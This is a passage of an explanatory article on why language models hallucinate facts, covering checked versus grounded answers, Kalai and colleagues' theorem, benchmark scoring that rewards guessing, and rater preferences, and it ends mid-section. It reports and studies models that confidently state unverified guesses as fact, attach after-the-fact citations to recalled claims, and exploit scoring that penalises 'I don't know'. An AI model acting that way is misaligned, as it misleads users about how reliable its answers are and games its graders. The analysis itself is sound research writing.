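# Confident factual hallucination and source-checked answers: why training can favour claims that nobody has verified

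## What separates a checked answer from a plausible one?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many people now ask them factual questions. The answers are often right, but when they are wrong, the wording may not show it. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

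Many chatbots can search the web, read what they find and answer from it. They do not always search, and when they do, some of their claims may still have no basis in what they read. Developers shape this behaviour in training, where people and other models score a system's answers and the system learns to produce answers that score well. If the scorers see only the finished text, a confident guess can score as well as a claim that the system looked up.

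Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the lighthouse at Port Ellery, an invented harbour town, went into service. The true year is 1874. The chatbot might arrive at an answer in four ways.

| Answer | How the model arrives at it | Is it true? | Does a cited page support it? | Did the model consult a source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | It opens the harbour authority's page and reads the date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
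| 1874 | It recalls the date | Yes | It cites none | No |
| 1871 | It recalls a wrong date | No | It cites none | No |
| 1847 | It opens a tourist board's page on which someone has swapped two digits | No | Yes | Yes |

An answer from memory draws only on what the model retained in training. An answer is checked if the system compared its claims with a source before giving it, and grounded if its retrieved or cited sources support its claims, even if those sources are wrong. If a source gives the year as 1847 when the correct year is 1874, an answer of 1847 checked against that source is grounded but false. An answer of 1874 from memory would be true despite being unchecked and ungrounded.

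### Truth, support and consultation

A claim is true if it matches the world, however the model arrived at it. The lighthouse went into service in 1874, so a model that gives that date is right even if it guessed.

Citation support is a relation between a claim and a page. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for it that later work still builds on. A page P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s". The page need not state the claim explicitly. In one of their examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The passage supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, because a reader can work out his age from the dates. The test deliberately leaves out whether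 the claim is true, so a tourist board page that says a lighthouse opened in 1847 supports that claim even if the date is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues wanted a separate measure for the quality of the source.

Sources also support claims to varying degrees. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations in models that search, points out that an answer can take a claim from a source but drop a critical qualifier or reverse the claim's direction. The study therefore grades each citing sentence on five levels and separately scores whether the source suited the question.

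The text of an answer may not show whether the model consulted a source before answering. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) study systems that retrieve documents and cite them. They call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. In their example, two models are asked for Germany's capital. One reads a document that names Berlin and answers from it. The other already has "Berlin" from training, finds a document that agrees, and cites that. The outputs are identical, but the second model's citation is an after-the-fact citation, because the model attached a source to a claim it had already produced from memory. Researchers need special experiments to detect this.

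Checking requires slightly less than causal influence in this sense. A model might recall 1874, open the harbour authority's page to make sure, find 1874 there and answer. The page did not supply the date, but a different date there could have changed the model's answer. A citation is merely decorative if a contrary page would have changed nothing.

"Hallucination" can mean a false claim or an unsupported one. If a model repeats the wrong answer 1847 from the page it read, the answer is a hallucination only in the first sense. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two criteria formally. Under the support criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference text does not establish. Under the truth criterion, it is one only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual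 claim that is untrue. The criteria give different results when an answer adds true details that are missing from the reference. If the reference answer is "1874" and the model replies "1874, with a lamp that burned paraffin", the reply is a hallucination under the support criterion even if the detail about paraffin is correct. An answer that draws on a full page of evidence is fairly likely to contain such details.

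### How a model answers from memory

A language model recalls a fact by calculating likely text, not by looking the fact up in a stored record. Training sets the model's weights, which are a very large number of internal parameters. Given a question, the model uses these weights to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It produces the digits of a date in the same way as the words around them, so if the weights happen to favour 1871, it writes 1871 as fluently as the rest of the sentence.

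*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storage from recall. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (who played at this club, and where this band played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, however, frontier models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts, and they were much worse at recalling rare facts than popular ones. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia as training text, so we can infer little from the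 storage figure about how well models retain the records of a small harbour.

A model also has to determine whether to answer at all. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes some of the computation behind this in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined by default, but a signal associated with familiar names suppressed that default. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan triggered the signal, while one about an unknown "Michael Batkin" did not. When the researchers switched the signal on themselves, the model asserted that Batkin plays chess. The same misfire can occur naturally when the model recognises a name but has retained nothing else about the person. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and the finding comes from a single older model.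 Still, it suggests that a model could answer 1871 because the name Port Ellery is familiar, even though it has not retained the date.

Declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", is abstention. It is a third outcome beside right and wrong, and a score that counts only right answers hides it. On SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. By accuracy alone o4-mini is slightly ahead. Of the questions that each model actually attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%. (Why accuracy scores push models towards guessing is a matter of its own.)

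A model needs some calibration to abstain at the right moments. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence are true. A model can be well calibrated without looking anything up. When it answers "probably 1874", that confidence may be very well calibrated, but the user still has no source for the date except the model.

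### How retrieval works

Retrieval puts text from outside into the model's input before it answers. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, includes a sample record of the process, a trace, for the question of when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. It runs as follows:

1. The model decides to search and writes a query, "claude shannon birth date".
2. The search system returns results, here a Wikipedia page with its title, address and content.
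3. The model reads the returned text as part of its input.
4. It writes an answer: Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan.
5. It attaches a citation, with the page's address and an excerpt.

The excerpt in the sample is cut off and gives the date of birth but not the town, so a reader who wants to confirm Petoskey has to open the page. A citation may visibly support only one of two claims in a sentence. In OpenAI's search tool, a reasoning model can also open a page and search it for a phrase. Developers can request the full list of pages the model consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites.

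The first decision is whether to search at all, and the model usually makes it. Under Anthropic's guide, Claude searches for information that is recent or liable to change, and answers directly when a question concerns established facts. A lighthouse's opening date is an established fact, so a model that follows this guidance could well answer from memory. Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four models and found that GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

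An answer written after a search can still contain unchecked claims. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and compared each with the pages that the search had returned. At least 15–20% of the claims matched none of the pages and had probably come from the model's memory. These claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy. ChatGPT's scored 2.84 on a scale up to 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. The effect of searching varied by model. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, switching search off lowered its factuality score from 3.50 to 2.81, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored marginally better without it. Another language model assigned these scores and came within one point of human raters only 67–77% of the time, so the GPT result deserves more weight than the small difference for Claude.

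### Where training comes in

In pretraining, a chatbot learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, none of which is labelled true or false. Developers then ask raters which of two answers is better and use these judgments, called preference data, to train a reward model. This second model gives any new answer a score, which is roughly a prediction of how much the raters would like it.

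The scores are used in reinforcement learning. The chatbot produces answers, receives a score for each, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score need not come from a reward model. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), an experiment on recall, the model answered factual questions without sources or intermediate reasoning, and each answer was marked right or wrong. Under such a scheme, the recalled 1874 earns full marks whether or not anyone looked it up, which is appropriate if recall is the skill being trained.

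Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers and researchers hand much of the grading to LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers. A judge's decisions depend on its instructions. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers from three small models by the truth criterion, and had seven LLM judges label the same answers under different prompts. For most pairings of judge and answering model, asking the judge about truth brought its labels closer to the human ones than asking whether the reference supported the answer. Asking about truth also made the judge's errors less skewed towards rejecting good answers.

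### What checking costs, and who pays

Checking costs money and takes time. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists a web search at one cent, plus the model's normal rate for the text it returns. According to Anthropic's guide, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and comparative research can take ten or more. The Shannon example used about 6,000 input tokens (pieces of text) to settle one date of birth. OpenAI warns developers that research across many sources can take several minutes.

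Checking can also make an answer look worse to a reader in a hurry. If the harbour authority's page had given only the year builders finished the tower, 1874, a careful answer would have to report that and admit that the page gives no date for the first lighting. The recalled answer just names a year.

The developer who builds the product pays the search fees, and the user waits for the results. During training, the laboratory pays for every search in every practice answer. The benefit goes to a user who would otherwise have believed 1871 and probably never have learned it was wrong. Developers can respond to this trade-off through the standing instructions that tell a model when to search. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 of 1,000 prompts, down from 634. Most of the difference between the two models remained, which suggests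 that it comes from the models and their training.

Two of the four lighthouse answers are the same sentence, and the other two differ from it only in the year. A grader who knows the correct year can reject 1871 and 1847, but cannot tell the 1874 that the model looked up from the 1874 that it recalled. A grader who has only the cited pages will approve 1847. The trace would show which answers followed a visit to a page, but not whether the page was right. Citations in the text are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model can attach one to a date it had already recalled. A grader who sees only the final text and does not know when the lighthouse opened may be unable to tell any of the four apart.

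## Why do models guess when they do not know?

A model that has not retained the date of the Port Ellery lighthouse will often name a year instead of saying that it does not know. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang explain this in two steps in the September 2025 paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. First, they argue that pretraining produces a model that invents certain kinds of fact even if everything it learned from was true. Second, later training could undo this, but developers compare their models on tests where a guess may earn a mark and "I don't know" almost never does. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for the journal *Nature* and added experiments on four commercial models.

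The first step is a theorem about an idealised learner. The second combines a short calculation with a claim about how laboratories develop their models.

### How true text yields false statements

A model trained on enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. But it can't infer a person's birthday from a million others, because birthdays have no such pattern. The 2025 paper turns this difference into a theorem by comparing the task of writing a true statement with the task of recognising one.

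Take a large but finite pool of plausible statements, such as "The Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1874" and the same sentence with other years. Each is either valid or an error. Now set a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from the pool. The task is to label each one. Any language model can serve as the labeller, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the pool, the label is "valid"; otherwise it is "error". The theorem ties mistakes on this test to the mistakes the model makes when it writes:

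error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements in the pool. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them.

The factor of two comes from counting the same mistake in two places. Suppose the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/|E|, so the statement wrongly passes as valid. It appears on the test with probability 1/(2|E|), because errors make up half the test and each is equally likely. When the model writes freely, it produces the statement with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. The opposite mistake is to reject a valid statement because the model gave it too little probability. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text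 does. When there are few valid statements below the threshold, they can account for only a little of that probability, so most of it goes to errors.

The bound therefore matters only when errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small. Birthdays meet the first condition, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The paper argues that the standard pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would find that improvement. With both corrections near zero, a model that mislabels 10% of the test statements writes errors at least about 20% of the time. If the facts have no pattern and the model has never seen them, it can do no better than chance on the test, and nearly everything it writes about them will be wrong.

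The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors at all. Real text contains plenty, which should make matters worse.

### Counting the facts that appear once

The paper uses singletons, which are questions that the training data answer exactly once, to estimate how many arbitrary facts of this kind a model will face. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N.

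A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance of seeing something new from the share of observations that have occurred only once. If 20% of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are of species that appear in it only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the training examples about birthdays concern people whose birthdays are mentioned only once, then about 20% of further birthday examples from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. The model still gives a date for these people because it has learned to write like its sources, which give dates.

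In full, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0. The second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and the third is about 1.5 points. The model must then err on at least 18% of questions. The paper also describes a learner that would err on at most about 20.1% in this case, so the bound leaves little slack. It does depend on scale. With one million examples the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed error rate drops below 8%. With ten thousand the formula guarantees nothing.

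The number of singletons, the facts a model has seen only once, indicates how many facts it has not seen at all. This does not mean that the model will get the singletons wrong, since it could memorise every one of them.

This simplified setting assumes that every answer is equally likely beforehand and independent of the others, that there is one way to write it, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Lighthouse dates would not be independent, for example, if a harbour board built several lighthouses in one decade. Even so, Kalai and colleagues report that an empirical follow-up by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship. National capitals also fit it. They appear repeatedly in training text, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

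The singleton rate explains invented references to books and articles less well. Authors repeat their references on home pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few should be singletons, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That agrees with the earlier finding that frontier models often fail to recall facts they have stored. The singleton rate therefore explains one source of false answers, but a model can also fail on facts that appear many times in its training data.

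The singleton result comes from a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework has no notion of truth outside the training distribution. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so a correct date found only in the harbour authority's records would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones.

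None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. OpenAI's paper gives a simple counterexample, a system that answers only from a list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The bound allows this system to make no errors because its δ is large, meaning that its output no longer matches the statistics of its training text. It could still be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense.

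*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, can fill gaps in a model's knowledge. According to OpenAI's paper, simple fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. This may be because such examples train a model to produce answers for which its weights held no basis, as it does when it guesses. More recent work has tried to train models directly to abstain instead.

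### Why "I don't know" scores nothing

If a test gives one mark for a right answer and none for anything else, a model whose best answer has probability c of being right earns c marks on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering therefore has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses "September 10" as someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would average about ten marks and give about 3,640 false birthdays, while a model that always abstained would get no marks.

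The incentive to guess is much larger on multiple-choice tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average on MMLU, a widely used exam with four options per question. On free-form questions, guessing beats abstaining only if the model has some information about the answer, which it nearly always does.

Test scores do not change a model's weights by themselves. According to Kalai and colleagues, they affect models because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and so drop methods that reduce hallucination but lower accuracy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that the link is more direct when a benchmark also supplies the training reward. Human raters who dislike hedged answers can also push models towards guessing. The same incentive to guess applies to a model with a search tool whenever its searches find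 nothing.

OpenAI's paper surveyed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to see how common such grading is. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, both multiple-choice exams, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Another is SWE-bench, in which models repair software, and a faulty repair scores the same as an admission of uncertainty. The tenth is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that has problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply that looks useful but contains a false date.

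The survey is small and probably overstates the case a little. One of the nine, IFEval, tests whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, so there is little for it to be uncertain about. The wider collection behind one of the leaderboards also includes questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. But the nine include benchmarks that Google and OpenAI quote when they release models, so the survey covers scores that developers care about.

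### Making a wrong answer cost something

The proposed remedy is to subtract marks for errors. Choose a threshold t, the confidence above which a model ought to answer. A right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with confidence c can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is above zero when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. Multiplying out gives c − ct > t − ct, and so c > t. Answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

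The penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for t = 0.5 and 0.75/0.25 = 3 for t = 0.75. (The 2025 paper misprints the second as 2; the *Nature* version corrects this.) The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence, while abstaining always scores 0.

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
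| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model that is 60% sure a date is 1874 should answer when an error loses 1 point and abstain when it loses 3. An examiner can get the same behaviour without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining and nothing for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% confident.

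Negative marking is an old idea. India's engineering entrance exam uses it, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and his co-authors claim to add two things to it. They would state the penalty in each question, which the *Nature* version calls an open rubric, and they would rescore the main benchmarks this way instead of adding specialised hallucination tests. They argue that if the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely guesses will score best under one penalty and a model that guesses often will score best under another, so developers will disagree about which penalty is right. If the penalty is stated, a single model can adapt and do well under all of them.

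Kalai and colleagues tried this with four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. As a simple safeguard, each model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table gives the average score per question with and without the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
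| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it each time, and would have adopted it each time if the penalty were stated. The safeguard also scored better under an open rubric with no penalty. That result is weaker evidence, because in that condition the researchers replaced the safeguard with a procedure that picked the better of the two answers.

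Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. GPT-5 averaged 0.05 when the researchers scored its ordinary answers with an unstated penalty of 1, and 0.18 when the question stated the penalty. The other three models improved too. All four became more cautious as the penalty rose, but they still averaged below zero under stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored better by never answering.

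### Would new scoring be enough?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the whole diagnosis. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that continue text by statistical association. The paper argues that such a network has no mechanism for withholding a continuation. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text and carry no information about whether a claim is true. Where training data are sparse, it fills the gap with something that sounds right. On this view, rewarding abstention only teaches the network to write "I don't know" in certain contexts, as one more pattern, and it has no way to determine when the phrase is warranted.

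The Licensing Oracle is a proposed external checker that compares each factual claim with a structured store of knowledge and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails the check. In experiments, it reportedly prevented all false answers and never forced the system to abstain wrongly.

This criticism is partly wrong. The 2025 paper does not attribute hallucination to incentives alone, since half of it concerns errors that arise in pretraining, before any grading. A transformer also needs no special mechanism to abstain, because it can generate "I don't know" as it would any other text. The disagreement is about whether a model has any usable signal of its own ignorance. In a side experiment relevant to this question, Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Without being told to guess, it abstained on 63.2% of questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When told to make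 its best guess, it abstained on only 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong.

When GPT-5-mini chose to answer, it was right about 43% of the time. When instructed to guess, it answered another 61.7% of all questions, but the share of questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed much the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right. A model with no signal of its own ignorance would have done about equally well on the questions it chose to answer and those it answered only when told to guess. This signal is a useful basis for abstention, though the model may have merely learned which questions look obscure, as Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply. Better scoring can encourage a model to act on it.

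The argument that incentives cannot supply missing facts is stronger. No scoring rule can give a model the date the Port Ellery lighthouse opened. At best, it can lead the model to say it does not know instead of falsely answering 1871, and a user who needs the date still needs a source. An external checker has a similar limit because it can confirm only what its own store of knowledge covers.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between the two camps. It holds that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline of hallucination, and that scoring which punishes abstention adds to it. Kalai and his co-authors hold a similar view of pretrained models but disagree about finished systems, which they think can avoid false answers by abstaining.

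The *Nature* study did not train any models, so it could not show whether new scoring changes a model's habits. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding a reward for saying "I don't know" to a form of reinforcement learning in which a program can verify the answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Showing the model examples of abstention beforehand could also help it abstain in more of the cases that called for it, but only if done carefully. These results are direct evidence that changing the reward can produce the intended behaviour. However, the most promising ones come from competition mathematics, where a wrong answer usually reflects faulty reasoning, so they may not carry over to questions where the model lacks the facts.

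Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge other limits. Real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that behaves well when given a rubric may still have to work out how much a mistake would matter. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out hedged answers such as "probably the 1870s", which might be the most useful thing the model could say about the lighthouse.

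### A benchmark that subtracts wrong answers

At least one prominent benchmark already penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests and ranks AI models, contains 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics in six domains. Its main measure, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. According to Artificial Analysis, the index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals, and a score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong. This amounts to subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, and a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A later version of the benchmark, v1.1, labels the figure a "Net Score".

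The same rule would reverse the ranking of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, where o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. Subtracting each model's percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of correct answers gives −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had positive scores, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have scored 0, matching or beating the other 36 models. Models also reached similar scores in different ways. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's high placing to a low hallucination rate and those of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

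In 2026, the most accurate models were still not the ones that guessed least. In April, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of answers right at its highest reasoning setting. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, and none of the three most accurate models was among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. By June, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's page was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which, judging by its name, has only about a billion parameters.

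The April leader got only 57% of these questions right, so a model that small cannot know nearly all the answers and must have declined most of the questions. OpenAI had predicted something similar. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate because it judges its own knowledge well or because it rarely answers. The index separates the two cases, because a model that declines every question scores 0 and only right answers can raise that score.

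## When do people rating answers prefer claims that nobody has checked?

A person choosing between two chatbot answers usually has no answer key like the one that comes with a benchmark such as SimpleQA. Someone who asks when the Port Ellery lighthouse opened, for example, presumably does not know the date. These choices become preference data, so whatever influences them can also influence a model's training.

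### What a rater sees, and what a check would take

A rater typically sees a question and two finished answers, sometimes with links. If the question is when a harbour light was first lit, one answer may contain a false date, 1871, and the other a note that the harbour authority's page doesn't include the date. The false answer looks more like a reply to the question.

To judge which answer is better, the rater would have to identify the claim, open the cited page or search for one, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. Checking whether the page itself is correct may take a second source.

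In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), trained crowd workers took about four minutes on average to judge an answer that had at least one citation. The researchers paid them $1.00 for such an answer and $0.38 for one without citations. At the stated rate of $15 an hour, those payments correspond to four minutes and one and a half minutes, so the workers spent more time on the citations than on everything else.

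Few rating tasks require raters to check an answer's claims. A rater who doesn't check them still has to choose, and may form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, drawing on decades of survey research.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured which faults lower a rater's score. They collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowd workers marked each text for ten kinds of error. Another group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using any criteria they liked. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score.

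Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed more about refusals (0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which take more effort to spot. So these raters penalised refusals more than the many benchmarks that score them the same as wrong answers.

Raters also let their general impression of a text affect their judgment of its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters a text that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

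In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. A separate group of raters scored how assertive each text sounded. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity had a correlation of 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that sounding assertive may make a text seem better, but a good text may also seem more assertive.

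The experiment tested whether assertive wording hides errors. The researchers marked 300 texts for each type of error to estimate how many errors the texts contained, leaving refusals out of the comparison. The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, missing more when the model had written authoritatively and fewer when it had written cautiously. The cautious tone made texts look less accurate to the crowd workers, who reported more factual errors in them than in ordinary texts. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

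This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers varied the tone themselves. However, telling a model to sound authoritative can also change what it claims, and the researchers concede that their own markings are not strictly unbiased. The models also date from 2023, and none of the tasks was a short factual question like the one about the lighthouse.

### Useful answers with worse citations

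Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four products that searched the web and wrote answers with citations. The 34 crowd workers rated how helpful and informative each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before judging its citations. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences.

| Product | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support | Usefulness (1–5) |
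|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Usefulness fell as the share of supporting citations rose, with a correlation of −0.96. The four pairs of averages in the table reproduce that figure, so this strong correlation compares only four products. The products also differed in many other ways, and the most and least useful were only 0.28 points apart.

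Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the pattern. A product that copies sentences from a page will usually cite them accurately, but those sentences may have little to do with the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources, so its citations were accurate but its answer was irrelevant. Bing Chat's sentences also had the greatest overlap with their sources, scoring 44.1 on a standard measure of shared wording, compared with an average of 31.3.

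On this explanation, raters marked down answers that missed the question; they did not favour bad citations. A model that strays from its sources has more freedom to write what the user wants to read. For example, a user who wants to know when a lighthouse opened may find an answer that names a year more useful than one that accurately cites the harbour authority on the lighthouse's height. If the year is wrong, a rater who has not checked the sources has no reason to mark the answer down.

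### Do irrelevant citations help an answer win?

More recent evidence comes from much larger collections of votes. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), members of the public put their own questions to two anonymous models that could search the web, and could vote for one of them at any point in the conversation. Over seven weeks, they held about 24,000 conversations, covering 13 models, and voted in 12,652 of them.

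The analysis estimates a strength s for each model and a weight β for each feature of an answer. The probability that a voter prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx))

where x is the difference between the two answers on that feature, on a standardised scale. A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to win, even after allowing for the strength of the models.

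Raters tended to prefer longer answers (β = 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). To test whether citation quality mattered, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations, had a language model split the answers into claims, and compared each claim with the page it cited. Citations that supported their claim had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. For either kind, an advantage of one unit gives an answer a 57% chance of winning when the two models are equally strong.

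For some of the irrelevant citations, the model had cited a loosely related page or drawn an inference that departed subtly from the page. A voter who glanced at such a source might well have accepted it. Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect, perhaps because some voters noticed the contradiction or because there were too few of these citations to measure an effect.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning but generally did better, and the top three models won more than 60% of their comparisons on average. Voters tended to reject answers that cited Wikipedia, possibly because its articles are long and broad, or because the question required recent news.

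### Experts who prefer fewer citations

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite. They analysed comparisons of answers to scientific questions from two existing datasets. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA supplied 169 by annotators who had doctorates or were working towards them. Both groups had access to the cited sources.

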